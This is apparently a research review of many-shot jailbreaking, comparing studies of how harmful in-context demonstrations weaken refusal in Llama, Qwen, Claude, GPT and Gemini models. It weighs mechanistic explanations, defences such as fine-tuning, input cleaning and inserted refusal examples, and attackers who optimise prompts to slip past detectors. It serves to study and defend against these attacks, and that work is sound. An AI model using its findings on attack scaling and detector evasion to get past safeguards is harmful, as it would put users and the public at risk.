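Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined how harmful demonstrations change the encoding of the target request in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations before the same request and recorded the encoding at the final token of the prompt. They plotted the encodings using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They derived two such directions from harmful and benign prompts shown on their own, so a new prompt's position on the plot indicates which kind it resembles.

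With one demonstration, the encodings lay on the harmful side in both models. With 16, they formed a separate cluster on the benign side, and the encodings for intermediate counts fell in order between the two. A gradual account of the attack would predict this result, which came from prompts far shorter than those in which Kim and colleagues saw refusal break down.

This movement is harder to interpret. A two-dimensional map discards most of an encoding with thousands of dimensions, and a correlation between position and refusal doesn't show that one causes the other. The appendix contains no causal test, which would push the encoding back towards the harmful side and check whether refusal returned. The closest test is the intervention by Bigelow and colleagues, but they used personality questions.

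The success rates also suggest that crossing to the benign side is not enough to make the model comply. The encoding crossed over completely after 16 demonstrations, but after 32, Qwen complied with about 40% and 44% of requests on two benchmarks. Another experiment in the same work found 22% compliance after 32 demonstrations. By any of these figures, the model refused most requests, unless the prompts on the map were much more effective than those in the main tests.

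The cause of the drift is also unclear because a control is missing. The map comes from prompts shown on their own, and a prompt preceded by 16 exchanges differs from them in length and format as well as content. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report no drift measurements with harmless demonstrations or with demonstrations in which the assistant refuses. Without these, the drift could reflect the growing length of the prompt. Dilution would also produce it, because the final encoding would move steadily away from the harmful side as the request contributed less to it and the surrounding text contributed more.

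### The derivation from fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues interpret the drift as implicit fine-tuning, arguing that harmful demonstrations act like fine-tuning steps without changing the model's parameters. In ordinary fine-tuning, a developer changes the parameters in small steps to make the training answers more probable. The gradient of the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of those answers, determines the direction of each step.

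The argument draws on an earlier result that a context's effect on part of a transformer layer can be rewritten as a small change to that layer's weights. Any text produces such a change, including harmless filler, and the formula doesn't include the probability of the harmful answers. So the result doesn't show that the change moves the model in the same direction as fine-tuning would.

For that step, Chen, Zhang and colleagues turn to the encoding of the request. Let $g_i$ be the shift that one unit of fine-tuning on demonstration $i$ would cause, and let $\eta$ be the step size. Their result for $N$ demonstrations is

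$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i,$$

with the minus sign of the original absorbed into $g_i$. But their calculation starts by defining the encoding after the demonstrations as the encoding that a fine-tuned model would have. It then works out what fine-tuning would do. This assumes the equivalence that it is meant to prove.

The division by $N$ causes another problem. If every demonstration causes the same shift $g$, the sum is $Ng$ and the total displacement is $\eta g$, whether there is one demonstration or sixteen. As written, the formula therefore does not explain why the encoding drifts as demonstrations accumulate, which it is supposed to do. Adding demonstrations would only make the average depend less on the particular examples.

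Without the division, which the paper's formula for ordinary fine-tuning also omits, sixteen demonstrations move the encoding sixteen times as far as one. But the derivation is a first-order approximation, which holds only for small shifts. In the published version, the error term grows with the square of a sum over the demonstrations. If the demonstrations all shift the encoding in the same direction, the bound on the error is 256 times as large at sixteen demonstrations as at one, and 65,536 times as large at 256. An approximation that works for a few demonstrations could therefore fail in the many-shot range.

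The theory also fits poorly with the defence it inspired, which adds a refusal example after the target request. Chen, Zhang and colleagues say this example shifts the encoding of the request back towards refusal. But in the usual design for chat models, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so an example placed after the request can't change the request's encoding, though it can influence the answer.

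They acknowledge that their approximation doesn't capture every detail of the architecture. The comparison with fine-tuning may still be a useful description, because both processes make compliance more likely by showing the model examples of it. To test the comparison directly, a researcher could fine-tune a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and check whether its encodings move in the same direction as they do when the demonstrations are in the prompt.

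### Induction heads and a simplified model

Anil and colleagues offer a more modest theory that uses a simplified model of how a transformer could learn from many examples. It builds on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a prompt contains "sky blue" and later "sky" again, an induction head attends to "blue", the word that followed "sky" the first time, and makes it more likely to come next.

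In the simplified model, information about each demonstration first collects at its last token. A single head then attends equally to all these last tokens and averages what it finds. If demonstration $i$ contributes the vector $v_i$, the head's output is

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i.$$

The remaining layers use this output to answer the final question. With few demonstrations, the average depends heavily on which ones happen to be in the prompt, and with many it settles down. Its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Because the later layers don't respond in a straight line to their input, this variance affects the expected success rate, which becomes

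$$P_n \approx P_\infty + \frac{c}{n},$$

where $P_\infty$ is the rate with unlimited demonstrations. That is a power law with an exponent of 1. The constant $c$ can have either sign, however. If it is negative, success rises with the number of demonstrations, and if it is positive, success falls. Averaging explains how the rate would approach its limit without explaining why demonstrations help the attacker.

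Anil and colleagues describe a second mechanism that gives the same exponent, a form of attention dilution. The special start token at the beginning of every prompt receives some of the head's attention. If it receives as much as $b$ demonstrations, its share in a prompt with $n$ demonstrations is $b/(b+n)$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ once $n$ is large. A safety instruction at the start of the prompt could lose influence in the same way, though the simplified model doesn't include one.

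This second route fits the drift experiment better than averaging does. The expected value of an average is the same for one demonstration as for sixteen, so averaging alone wouldn't move the typical encoding. But if the start token receives as much attention as eight demonstrations, then 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations receive 11%, 20%, 33%, 50% and 67% of the attention, and the head's output moves steadily away from its starting point over the range in which Chen, Zhang and colleagues saw the encodings cross over. Since the head reads one token per demonstration, dilution here depends on the number of demonstrations, and making them longer would not increase it.

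A weakness of both routes is that they fix the exponent, while measured exponents vary. With an exponent of 1, half of the fall in negative log-likelihood on the malicious requests would occur between the first and second demonstrations, and three-quarters would occur by the fourth. In the measured curves, the fall is spread over all six doublings up to 64 demonstrations. The simplified model also omits safety training. Anil and colleagues leave testing both routes to future work.

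Llama 3.1 8B would be a natural model to test first, since *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* and the drift experiment both used it. Measuring attention, encodings and negative log-likelihood on the same prompts would show whether the three change together.

### Short prompts and long ones

Dilution better explains the effects of long neutral text. Essays and placeholder Latin contain no harmful answers to learn from, so implicit fine-tuning on harmful examples can't explain why they weakened refusal in some models. Dilution also fits the falling refusal component in long reasoning and most of the decline in the classifiers. If dilution is the cause, a model that still refuses at 64,000 tokens most likely has attention scores for harmful requests that are high enough to offset it, or that grow with length.

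The content of the demonstrations matters more in short prompts, as Zhang, Mistry and colleagues found when they varied how many of eight demonstrations were harmful. Both the two-mode Bayesian model and an account in which examples of compliance push the encoding towards compliance can explain this result. Neither attention dilution nor learning from harmful examples explains why one harmless exchange was so effective on Llama 70B.

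Both mechanisms could operate in the same model. The 20-token request in the softmax example counts for nearly 3,000 ordinary tokens. If each demonstration attracts as much attention as 500 ordinary tokens, sixteen demonstrations would reduce the request's share of attention to 27%, the same as 8,000 tokens of neutral filler would. The demonstrations should still weaken refusal more than the filler, because they also supply examples of compliance. Past tens of thousands of tokens, filler alone could take enough attention away from the request for refusal to fail.

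Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing prompts of equal length in which the assistant either complies with every harmful request or refuses every one. If dilution is the only cause, both prompts should weaken the refusal signal by about the same amount. If the model also learns from the assistant's responses in the prompt, the refusals should strengthen the signal.

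## Whether defences move the boundary or remove it

A test at a single shot count can show that a defence works, but not whether it moves the boundary or removes it. A defence that only raises the power law's intercept moves the boundary to a higher shot count, while one that brings the exponent to zero removes it, because a longer prompt then doesn't help the attacker.

In the worked example with $C = 20$ and $a = 0.5$, doubling $C$ only raised the number of demonstrations needed for a 10% probability from 75 to 302. With an exponent of zero, the negative log-likelihood would stay at 20, a probability of about two in a billion, however many demonstrations the attacker added. Raising the floor $K$ to 3 would also help, because the probability could then never exceed 5%.

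To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test a defence over a range of shot counts, and preferably measure negative log-likelihood as well as attack success rate. They did this in the main training experiments, but mostly reported only success rates when testing prompt-level defences.

### Anthropic's training experiments

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve while Anthropic's models were being trained, using the insult test for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and tests of insults and deception for reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept without lowering the exponent. The trained models were less likely to misbehave without demonstrations, but adding demonstrations still weakened their resistance about as fast as before. Anil and colleagues concluded that more training of the same kind would not protect a model at every prompt length.

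They then trained models on the attack itself. For supervised fine-tuning, they paired prompts containing up to ten harmful demonstrations with harmless replies, and tested the resulting model on prompts with up to 30. For reinforcement learning, they took a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the usual harmful requests in its training prompts with attacks of up to ten demonstrations, so that the model was penalised whenever an attack worked. In both cases the intercept rose again, while the exponent and the floor $K$ changed little. Giving the attacks a larger share of the reinforcement-learning prompts, up to half, made no qualitative difference.

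After enough of the supervised training, demonstrations of harmless answers no longer made a harmless answer more probable, because the model already gave such answers without any examples. Harmful demonstrations could still make harmless answers less likely.

The evidence for an unchanged exponent is limited. The tests stop at about 30 demonstrations, and the negative log-likelihoods lie between roughly 250 and 330, so a modest flattening would be hard to see. The training attacks were also short, so these experiments don't show what training on attacks with 50 or 100 demonstrations would do. Anil and colleagues say a qualitatively different training method might work better.

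They also concede that a higher intercept might be enough in practice, because a deployed model has a limited context window. At about 340 tokens per demonstration, a window of a million tokens holds roughly 2,900 demonstrations. The attack on Claude 2.0 reached a 51% success rate on deception at 128 demonstrations. The exponent was roughly 0.7, so a defence would have to multiply $C$ by about nine before the attack needed 2,900 demonstrations to reach the same rate. That is a large but finite increase, and a model with a smaller window would need less.

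Attackers can also combine methods. In tests, adding another kind of jailbreak to the demonstrations let the attack succeed with fewer of them. A combination that halves $C$ cancels the gain from a defence that doubled it, so a developer who relies on the intercept must leave a margin for attacks that nobody has tried yet. Shortening the context window would also limit the attack, but would make the model less useful.

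### Fine-tuning and input cleaning on Llama 3.1

Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery reached a more hopeful result a year later in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study. The pair reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, then tested two defences, separately and together.

The simpler defence is input cleaning. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's, and the company hosting a model can strip those markers from anything a user submits. An attacker then has to label the speakers in ordinary text. Ackerman and Panickssery simulated this by running the attack with substitute labels.

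The other defence is fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks with 8 to about 50 harmful demonstrations, or up to about 65 for insults, and each ended with the assistant refusing or answering politely. Half of these attacks used the standard markers and half used substitute labels. The rest of the examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, which Ackerman and Panickssery included to preserve the model's ability to converse and to learn from examples.

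The tests used new examples from the two training collections, as well as two collections of harmful requests that the model had not trained on. Two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers judged inappropriate, averaged over the two judges. Prompts had 48 demonstrations, except in set 3, where only 28 would fit.

| Test set | No added defence | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
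|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 (in training) | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 (new) | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 (new) | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Insults (in training) | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The "no added defence" condition still includes Meta's own training against many-shot attacks. Even so, the 8B model failed far more often here than in the tests by Kim and colleagues, who used a different, pre-screened set of requests.

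Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the failures at these shot counts. On set 1, the fine-tuned model gave an inappropriate answer to about 3% of requests with no demonstrations, 3% with 4 and 2% with 48. Without fine-tuning, the rate of insults rose from about 2% with no demonstrations to 42% with 4 and 96.5% with 48.

The negative log-likelihoods show whether the curve itself changed. Ackerman and Panickssery averaged them over the tokens of each answer and fitted a straight line to their logarithm. The slopes below give the change per doubling of the shot count, with margins of error of 0.001 or 0.002. A negative slope means added demonstrations make the harmful answer more probable.

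| Test set | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Set 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Set 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

The slopes look tiny because they describe an average per token. If that average falls from 1.1 to 0.9, a 100-token answer becomes almost 500 million times more probable.

On three of the four sets, fine-tuning brought the slope to zero or above, so adding demonstrations within the tested range no longer helped the attacker. Input cleaning significantly flattened the slope for harmful requests but left it at −0.013 for insults. The intercepts changed less consistently. They were slightly lower on three sets with fine-tuning alone than with input cleaning alone. These results are almost the reverse of those of Anil and colleagues, who found that training changed the intercept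 but hardly changed the exponent.

On set 1 the slope stayed negative, even though the model had trained on examples from that set. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would start to fail there at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. The defence therefore moved the boundary on this set without removing it.

The estimate of 256 demonstrations is very rough. It assumes that failures begin when the average negative log-likelihood per token falls to 1.0. Yet with input cleaning alone, the model was slightly below that value at 48 demonstrations and failed on only 1% of requests. Using the published slope and intercept, the average also reaches 1.0 at closer to 550 demonstrations, and slopes at the two ends of the margin of error give a range from about 200 to 2,200.

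### The cost to ordinary abilities

A model could resist in-context attacks by ignoring examples. Ackerman and Panickssery checked for this with a task that the model could learn only from the prompt. Each example showed a string of sixteen ones and zeros followed by sixteen matching labels, each "even" or "odd", with no instructions. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original with 1 to 64 examples.

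This result counts against Anil and colleagues' prediction that protecting a model without harming in-context learning might be difficult. However, it comes from a single task that is quite close to the number puzzles in the training data. Translation, classification or writing in a given style would be a broader test, especially with examples laid out as a conversation, because the training taught the model to distrust some prompts with that layout.

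Fine-tuning mostly preserved the model's other abilities. The fine-tuned model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than the original and still refused harmful ones. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation over two turns, it scored 7.73 and the original scored 7.85, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest decline was in style. When the judges compared the two models' replies in long harmless conversations, they preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model wrote shorter explanations and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that more varied training conversations would fix this.

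They also tried to mark the difference between user and assistant text directly in the model's activations, but the intervention was either too weak to matter or also disrupted normal processing. Training the model to predict the invented assistant's replies flattened the curves further, but they abandoned this because the model might have learned the harmful behaviour from those replies.

### Whether the later result overturns the earlier one

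Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference partly to the substitute labels in their training examples. They report that without these labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. They suggest that with input cleaning, some of Llama 3.1 8B's resistance may come from the small model failing to recognise text with unfamiliar labels as a conversation. A larger model would probably recognise it. Claude 2.0 did in the 2024 tests, where changing the labels even helped the attacker.

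The difference in attack lengths may matter more. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to 10 demonstrations and tested with up to 30, so most of their test prompts were longer than anything in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to about 50 and tested with up to 48, so the model had seen attacks of similar length even when the requests were new. A model that had learned to refuse after any run of 8 to 50 harmful exchanges would produce their flat curves, regardless of how it responded after 500.

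The two studies are therefore compatible. Training may flatten the curve over the lengths it covers and leave the slope intact beyond them. In that case a developer could protect a model by training on attacks that fill its whole context window, which would be expensive for a window of a million tokens but possible in principle. Ackerman and Panickssery similarly suggest that if the slope returned at higher counts, fine-tuning on longer attacks might remove it.

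The 2025 experiments stopped at 48 demonstrations because the researchers took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens. Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with a window of 128,000 tokens, so it should be possible to test the fine-tuned model at 256 demonstrations and well beyond. The 2025 result shows that training can change the exponent, which the 2024 experiments had given reason to doubt, but it doesn't show that a trained model can withstand a prompt of any length.

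### Refusal examples and warnings in the prompt

A company can also add text to each prompt without changing the model. In the paper that introduced the In-Context Attack, Wei and colleagues also proposed a defence that adds examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests. These should make the model more likely to refuse, just as examples of compliance can make it more likely to comply.

Anil and colleagues placed refusal examples at the start of a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations about deception. This cut the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Even that small reduction is uncertain, because their main experiment measured a 73% success rate for the same category and shot count with no defence. The two undefended rates differ by 12 points, which is more than the 7-point reduction from the defence.

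A written warning against being jailbroken, placed before and after the prompt, did far better, cutting the attack's success rate to 2% at 205 demonstrations. Shorter attacks showed a similar pattern. The rate at 205 demonstrations does not establish whether the warning lowered the exponent or raised the intercept a long way. Anil and colleagues did not test whether the warning made the model refuse harmless requests or perform worse on ordinary tasks.

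Refusal examples worked better in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The researchers attacked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B with 50 harmful demonstrations. The average success rate was 45.4% without a defence and 20.3% with a fixed set of refusal examples. It fell to 7.4% when the system instead selected the examples most similar to each prompt from a pool of 50,000 refused requests. With this selection, the rate ranged from 0.5% on Llama to 14.0% on Qwen. The added prompt text also includes an instruction to answer safely, which may account for part of the effect.

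The search slows the defence, raising total running time on a standard knowledge test from 49 to 81 seconds. Average scores on school mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, but Llama's score on a coding test fell from 61.6% to 57.3%.

A third group, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, included fixed refusal examples as a comparison for their own method. These are the success rates from the three studies, in per cent:

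| Study | Model | Harmful demonstrations | No defence | Fixed refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | 205 | 61 | 54 |
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 34.5 | 14.5 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 63.5 | 55.0 |

How well refusal examples work probably depends more on the choice of examples, their layout or the surrounding instructions than on the number of harmful demonstrations they have to counteract. In the bottom row, refusal examples did little against only 32 demonstrations, on the same model as in the row above, so it is doubtful that a few refusals can outweigh 50 harmful demonstrations but not 205.

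### One refusal example after the request

Chen, Zhang and colleagues derived their defence from their account of representation drift, but its results can hold even if that account is wrong. They place a single refusal example, a short harmful question with a one-line refusal, after the target request.

The position of the refusal example made a large difference. On Llama 3.1 8B with 32 harmful demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests without the defence. The rate was 58.0% with the refusal example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. On AdvBench, the rate was 74.8% without the defence and 69.0%, 51.2% and 4.5% for the same three positions. The results of Anil and colleagues fit this pattern too. Their refusal examples came at the start and barely helped, while their successful warning appeared at both ends of the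 prompt.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of harmful demonstrations from 32 to 256, which makes theirs the most relevant of the prompt-level tests:

| Model | No defence | With one refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | peak of 63.5%, at 64 demonstrations | below 4.2% throughout |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.0% rising to 39.5% | below 3.5% throughout |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | rising to 10.7% at 256 | below 2.1% throughout |
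| DeepSeek-V3 | rising to 12.1% at 256 | below 2.5% throughout |

These figures conflict with the main results in the same paper, which are 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen at 32 demonstrations. In the sweep, the same percentages appear at 64 demonstrations for Llama and at the top of the range for Qwen. Because both percentages match to a decimal place, an error in one set of shot counts is more likely than a coincidence.

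The error matters for judging whether the defence moves the boundary. On Qwen, minus the logarithm of the undefended success rate falls by 39% between 32 and 256 demonstrations, the two ends of the sweep. If the defence had only raised the intercept, the same quantity would also fall by 39% with the defence in place, and the success rate would rise from 3.5% at 32 demonstrations, the rate in the main results, to about 13% at 256. The reported rate never gets that high, so the exponent must have fallen as well. But if the 3.5% belongs to 256 demonstrations, a higher intercept alone would explain it, with a rate of about 0.4% at 32. The difference between 0.4% and 3.5% would be hard to see on a chart, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues report no negative log-likelihoods that could settle the question.

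Llama's results are even less informative about long attacks. Without the defence, the attack's success rate peaked at 64 demonstrations, so longer prompts did not test the defence against a stronger attack. The defended rates on all four models are also so low that errors by the automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, could account for much of the remaining measured success.

The side effects appear small. Llama wrongly refused 9.2% of harmless requests on one test, up from 9.0%, and its score in school mathematics fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. Qwen's false refusals doubled on another test, though only from 1.6% to 3.2%. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 demonstrations. By comparison, a training method called MUSE left the attack success rate on Llama at 25.0% and raised false refusals on the first test to 28.0%.

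Chen, Zhang and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who know about it, and they leave such tests to future work. They ran four published attacks, some of which adapt to the model's replies, but none was designed with the added example in mind. The same example protects every prompt and appears in the paper, so a determined attacker could prepare for it.

### A gated defence and informed attackers

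Zhang, Mistry and colleagues tested their defence against informed attackers in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. A separate detector first scores each prompt for risk. The system passes low-scoring prompts through unchanged and refuses high-scoring ones. When the score falls in between, as it did for 78% of harmful text prompts, the system inserts five harmless demonstrations just before the target request.

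On Qwen3-VL 8B, combining a detector's outright refusals with inserted examples cut the success rate of text attacks with eight harmful demonstrations from 53.1% to 24.4%. The model's average score on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 72.1 to 71.5. Adding harmless demonstrations to every prompt worked less well, leaving the attack success rate at 36.5% and reducing the task score to 70.3. In the combined defence, the inserted examples contributed more than the refusals. Insertion alone cut the attack success rate to 30.1%, while refusals alone cut it to 45.1%.

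Zhang and colleagues' two-mode model implies that inserting harmless demonstrations only moves the boundary, though they did not vary the shot count with the defence in place. In the model, five harmless demonstrations subtract a fixed amount of evidence, which an attacker can offset by adding more harmful ones. The same reasoning would apply to any fixed set of refusal examples, unless the attack's later demonstrations add so little evidence that the total levels off.

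When attackers optimised their prompts to look harmless to the detector, text attacks on Qwen3-VL 8B succeeded 45.2% of the time at the strongest setting, recovering almost three-quarters of the success lost to the defence. Hardening the detector lowered the rate to 39.2%. The defence also weakened when the harmful demonstrations covered many topics, because the same few harmless examples could not counter all of them. Zhang and colleagues considered matching the examples to each topic, but decided against it because of the extra training and complexity.

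## Where the published sweeps put the boundary

The number of demonstrations needed for clear success ranges from one to several hundred in the reported sweeps. For every sweep, the table below lists the lowest tested number at which the attack success rate is at least 20 percentage points higher than with no demonstrations. If a sweep did not test the attack with no demonstrations, the table assumes a success rate of zero for that case.

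| Study | Date | Models | Demonstrations | Measure | First clear success | End of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 2023 | Vicuna, Llama 2, Qwen, GPT-4 | 0–20 | Success rate | 5–10 | Flattens on Vicuna |
| Anil and colleagues | 2024 | Claude 2.0 | 4–205 | Both | 64–128 (insults: 8 or fewer) | Mostly still rising |
| Ackerman and Panickssery | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0–48 | Both | 4 for insults, 5–48 for harmful requests | Still rising |
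| Kim and colleagues | 2025 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen 2.5 | 0–2,048 | Success rate | 1–2 on three models, 512 on a fourth | Falls, then rebounds on some models |
| *Involuntary In-Context Learning* | 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0–5 | Success rate | 1 | Still rising |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | May 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | 32–256 | Success rate | 32–64 on Llama and Qwen, never on the others | Falls on Llama, rises on the others |
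| Zhang, Mistry and colleagues | September 2026 | Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0–12 | Success rate | 4–8 | Still rising |

A sweep can locate a boundary only within the range of demonstration counts it tests, so one that starts at 32 would miss a boundary at 8, and one that stops at 12 would miss a boundary at 100. Gaps between the tested counts add uncertainty. Ackerman and Panickssery had judges score answers only at 0, 4 and the maximum count, so for harmful requests the boundary could lie almost anywhere between 5 and 48.

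Most of the boundaries fall between 4 and 128 shots. The lowest counts from Kim and colleagues come from prompts with a role-play instruction that already pushed the model to comply.

### The rate at zero demonstrations

An attack that succeeds 20% of the time before any demonstrations needs a smaller increase to look successful than one that starts near zero. Without demonstrations, GPT-4 complied with none of the AdvBench requests, while Qwen3-VL 2B complied with 37% of the text requests in Zhang and colleagues' test.

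Twelve text demonstrations raised the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 from 10.8% to 46.9%, a gain of 2.0 in the two-mode model's log-odds. From a starting rate of 0.1%, the same gain would raise the success rate to only 0.7%. A model that started there would seem resistant to the attack and GPT-5.4 would seem vulnerable, even though the demonstrations had the same effect on the log-odds for both.

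This calculation treats all requests alike, but they may differ. A starting rate of 10.8% could mean that GPT-5.4 had about a one in nine chance of answering each request, or that it always answered about one request in nine and firmly refused the rest. In the second case, the demonstrations did more than the average suggests, because they had to overcome firm refusals. Results for each request would show which case is closer to the truth.

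### The strength and length of each demonstration

Demonstrations can range in length from a sentence to a page. Kim and colleagues used demonstrations of roughly 60 to 1,000 tokens, and those in the longest Claude 2.0 prompts averaged about 340 tokens.

Arora and colleagues studied how example length affects in-context learning in small models that they trained from scratch on artificial sequences. The models learned faster per example when the examples were longer, and this effect was stronger in the larger models. The comparison is harder with real models because longer demonstrations also make the prompt longer. If the result carries over to real models, a sweep with page-long demonstrations should find a lower boundary than one with single-sentence demonstrations.

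Strength had a similar effect in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. All seven of their models complied more often after eight text demonstrations at the highest strength than after twelve at the ordinary strength. Qwen3-VL 8B, for example, complied with 69% of requests after the eight and 62% after the twelve. The target request also changed with the strength setting, so the demonstrations account for only part of the difference.

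### The judge

Ackerman and Panickssery had two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, score the same answers. The original model's failure rates under the longest attacks with the standard speaker markers differed between the judges by at most two percentage points on each of the four test sets. On insults with substitute markers, Claude judged 73% of the same model's answers inappropriate and GPT-4 judged 54% inappropriate. A judge that performs well on one kind of attack can therefore be unreliable on another.

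Such a difference can move the boundary. If a stricter judge had accepted only half of Claude 2.0's answers to requests about deception that were counted as successes, the success rate at 64 demonstrations would have been 18% instead of 37%, and the first clear success would have come at 128 demonstrations.

### The cut-off for success

A different cut-off changes both the counts and the order of the models. These are the lowest tested counts at which five attacks reached success rates of 10%, 20% and 50%:

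| Attack | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, AdvBench | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-4, AdvBench | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Claude 2.0, deception | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| GPT-5.4, text | 0 | 4 | not by 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text | by 256 | not by 256 | not by 256 |

GPT-5.4 looks like the weakest model at the 10% cut-off, which it passed without any demonstrations, but Vicuna reaches 50% with the fewest. The choice of cut-off matters most for models whose curves rise gradually. Moving it from 10% to 50% multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by four for Claude 2.0 but by only one and a half for GPT-4.

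### Safety training

Several groups tested Llama 3.1 8B, so their results can be compared with the safety training held fixed. Kim and colleagues measured a success rate of 0% with 64 demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery used 48 demonstrations and measured 45% on one set of harmful requests and 29% on another. Chen, Wei and colleagues found 34.5% with 50 demonstrations, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported a peak of 63.5%. The spread of more than 60 points must come from differences in the requests, demonstrations, instructions and judges.

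Safety training can evidently matter a great deal, but comparing boundaries from different papers is a poor way to measure its effect. Differences between models are easier to see within a single study. Under matched conditions, Wei and colleagues found clear success on AdvBench at 5 demonstrations for Vicuna and Qwen and at 10 for Llama 2 and GPT-4. The boundaries in the September 2026 sweep were also within a factor of two of each other. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gap between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B failed often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 rarely did.

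### GPT-5.4 at 12 demonstrations and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 256

The oddest pair of results in the table comes from two recent commercial models. After 12 demonstrations, GPT-5.4 complied with 52% of requests when the attack used images and 53% when it combined images and text. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with only 10.7%, even after 256 text demonstrations.

Much of this gap existed before the first demonstration. With no demonstrations, GPT-5.4 complied with 15.8% of the image requests and 21.1% of the combined ones, more than Gemini 2.5 Flash did with 256. Adding 12 demonstrations raised GPT-5.4's log-odds of compliance by 1.8 for image requests and 1.5 for combined ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues began their sweep at 32 demonstrations, so Gemini's starting rate is unknown. If it was below 2%, the 256 text demonstrations raised Gemini's log-odds by more than the 12 multimodal ones raised GPT-5.4's.

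A difference between developers probably doesn't explain the rest. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a later model from the same line, complied with 55.5% of image requests after 12 demonstrations. Either the newer model is much easier to attack or, as seems more likely, the two studies measured different things.

The main benchmark in the September study includes requests for legal, financial and medical advice, but these milder requests don't explain the high success rate on Qwen3-VL 8B. Zhang and colleagues also attacked that model on AdvBench, which consists of plainly harmful requests. With eight text demonstrations, the success rate was 54.7% on AdvBench and 53.1% on the main benchmark. There is no matching test for GPT-5.4.

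The studies also used different judges, GPT-5 in one and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, in the other. Llama Guard could at least record high success rates on commercial models. With Llama Guard as the judge, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation succeeded on 100% of AdvBench requests with GPT-4o and 89% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The plain attack with 32 demonstrations succeeded on only about 10% with either model.

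That contrast suggests that the commercial models resisted plain many-shot prompts in particular. Their developers may have trained them against the attack after it was published in 2024, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Zhang and colleagues altered both the demonstrations and the target request, so their prompts may have looked less like the attack that such training covers. The most plausible explanation combines the models' resistance to plain prompts with these alterations. Running unaltered demonstrations on both models with the same judge would test this explanation.

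### What stronger safety training does under each law

The power law and the Bayesian S-curve can both describe a model that resists a few demonstrations and fails after many, but they predict different amounts of protection from further safety training.

Suppose the training makes harmful behaviour ten times less likely at the start. In the Bayesian model, an attacker can make up for this with about 4.6 more demonstrations of 0.5 units each, whatever the target success rate. In the power law, a tenfold cut in the probability after one demonstration raises $C$ from 20 to 22.3 in the worked example. With an exponent of 0.5, that multiplies every count by 1.24. The table shows the counts for a prior of 0.1% in the Bayesian model and $C = 20$ in the power law, before and after such cuts:

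| Tenfold cuts | Bayesian, 10% target | Bayesian, 50% target | Power law, 10% target | Power law, 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 14 | 75 | 833 |
| One | 14 | 18 | 94 | 1,035 |
| Two | 19 | 23 | 114 | 1,260 |

The counts depend on the invented parameters, but the pattern of increases does not. In the Bayesian columns, each cut adds the same number of demonstrations at both targets. In the power-law columns, the first cut adds 18 at the 10% target and about 200 at the 50% target. A developer with several versions of one model, each with more safety training than the last, could check which pattern holds.

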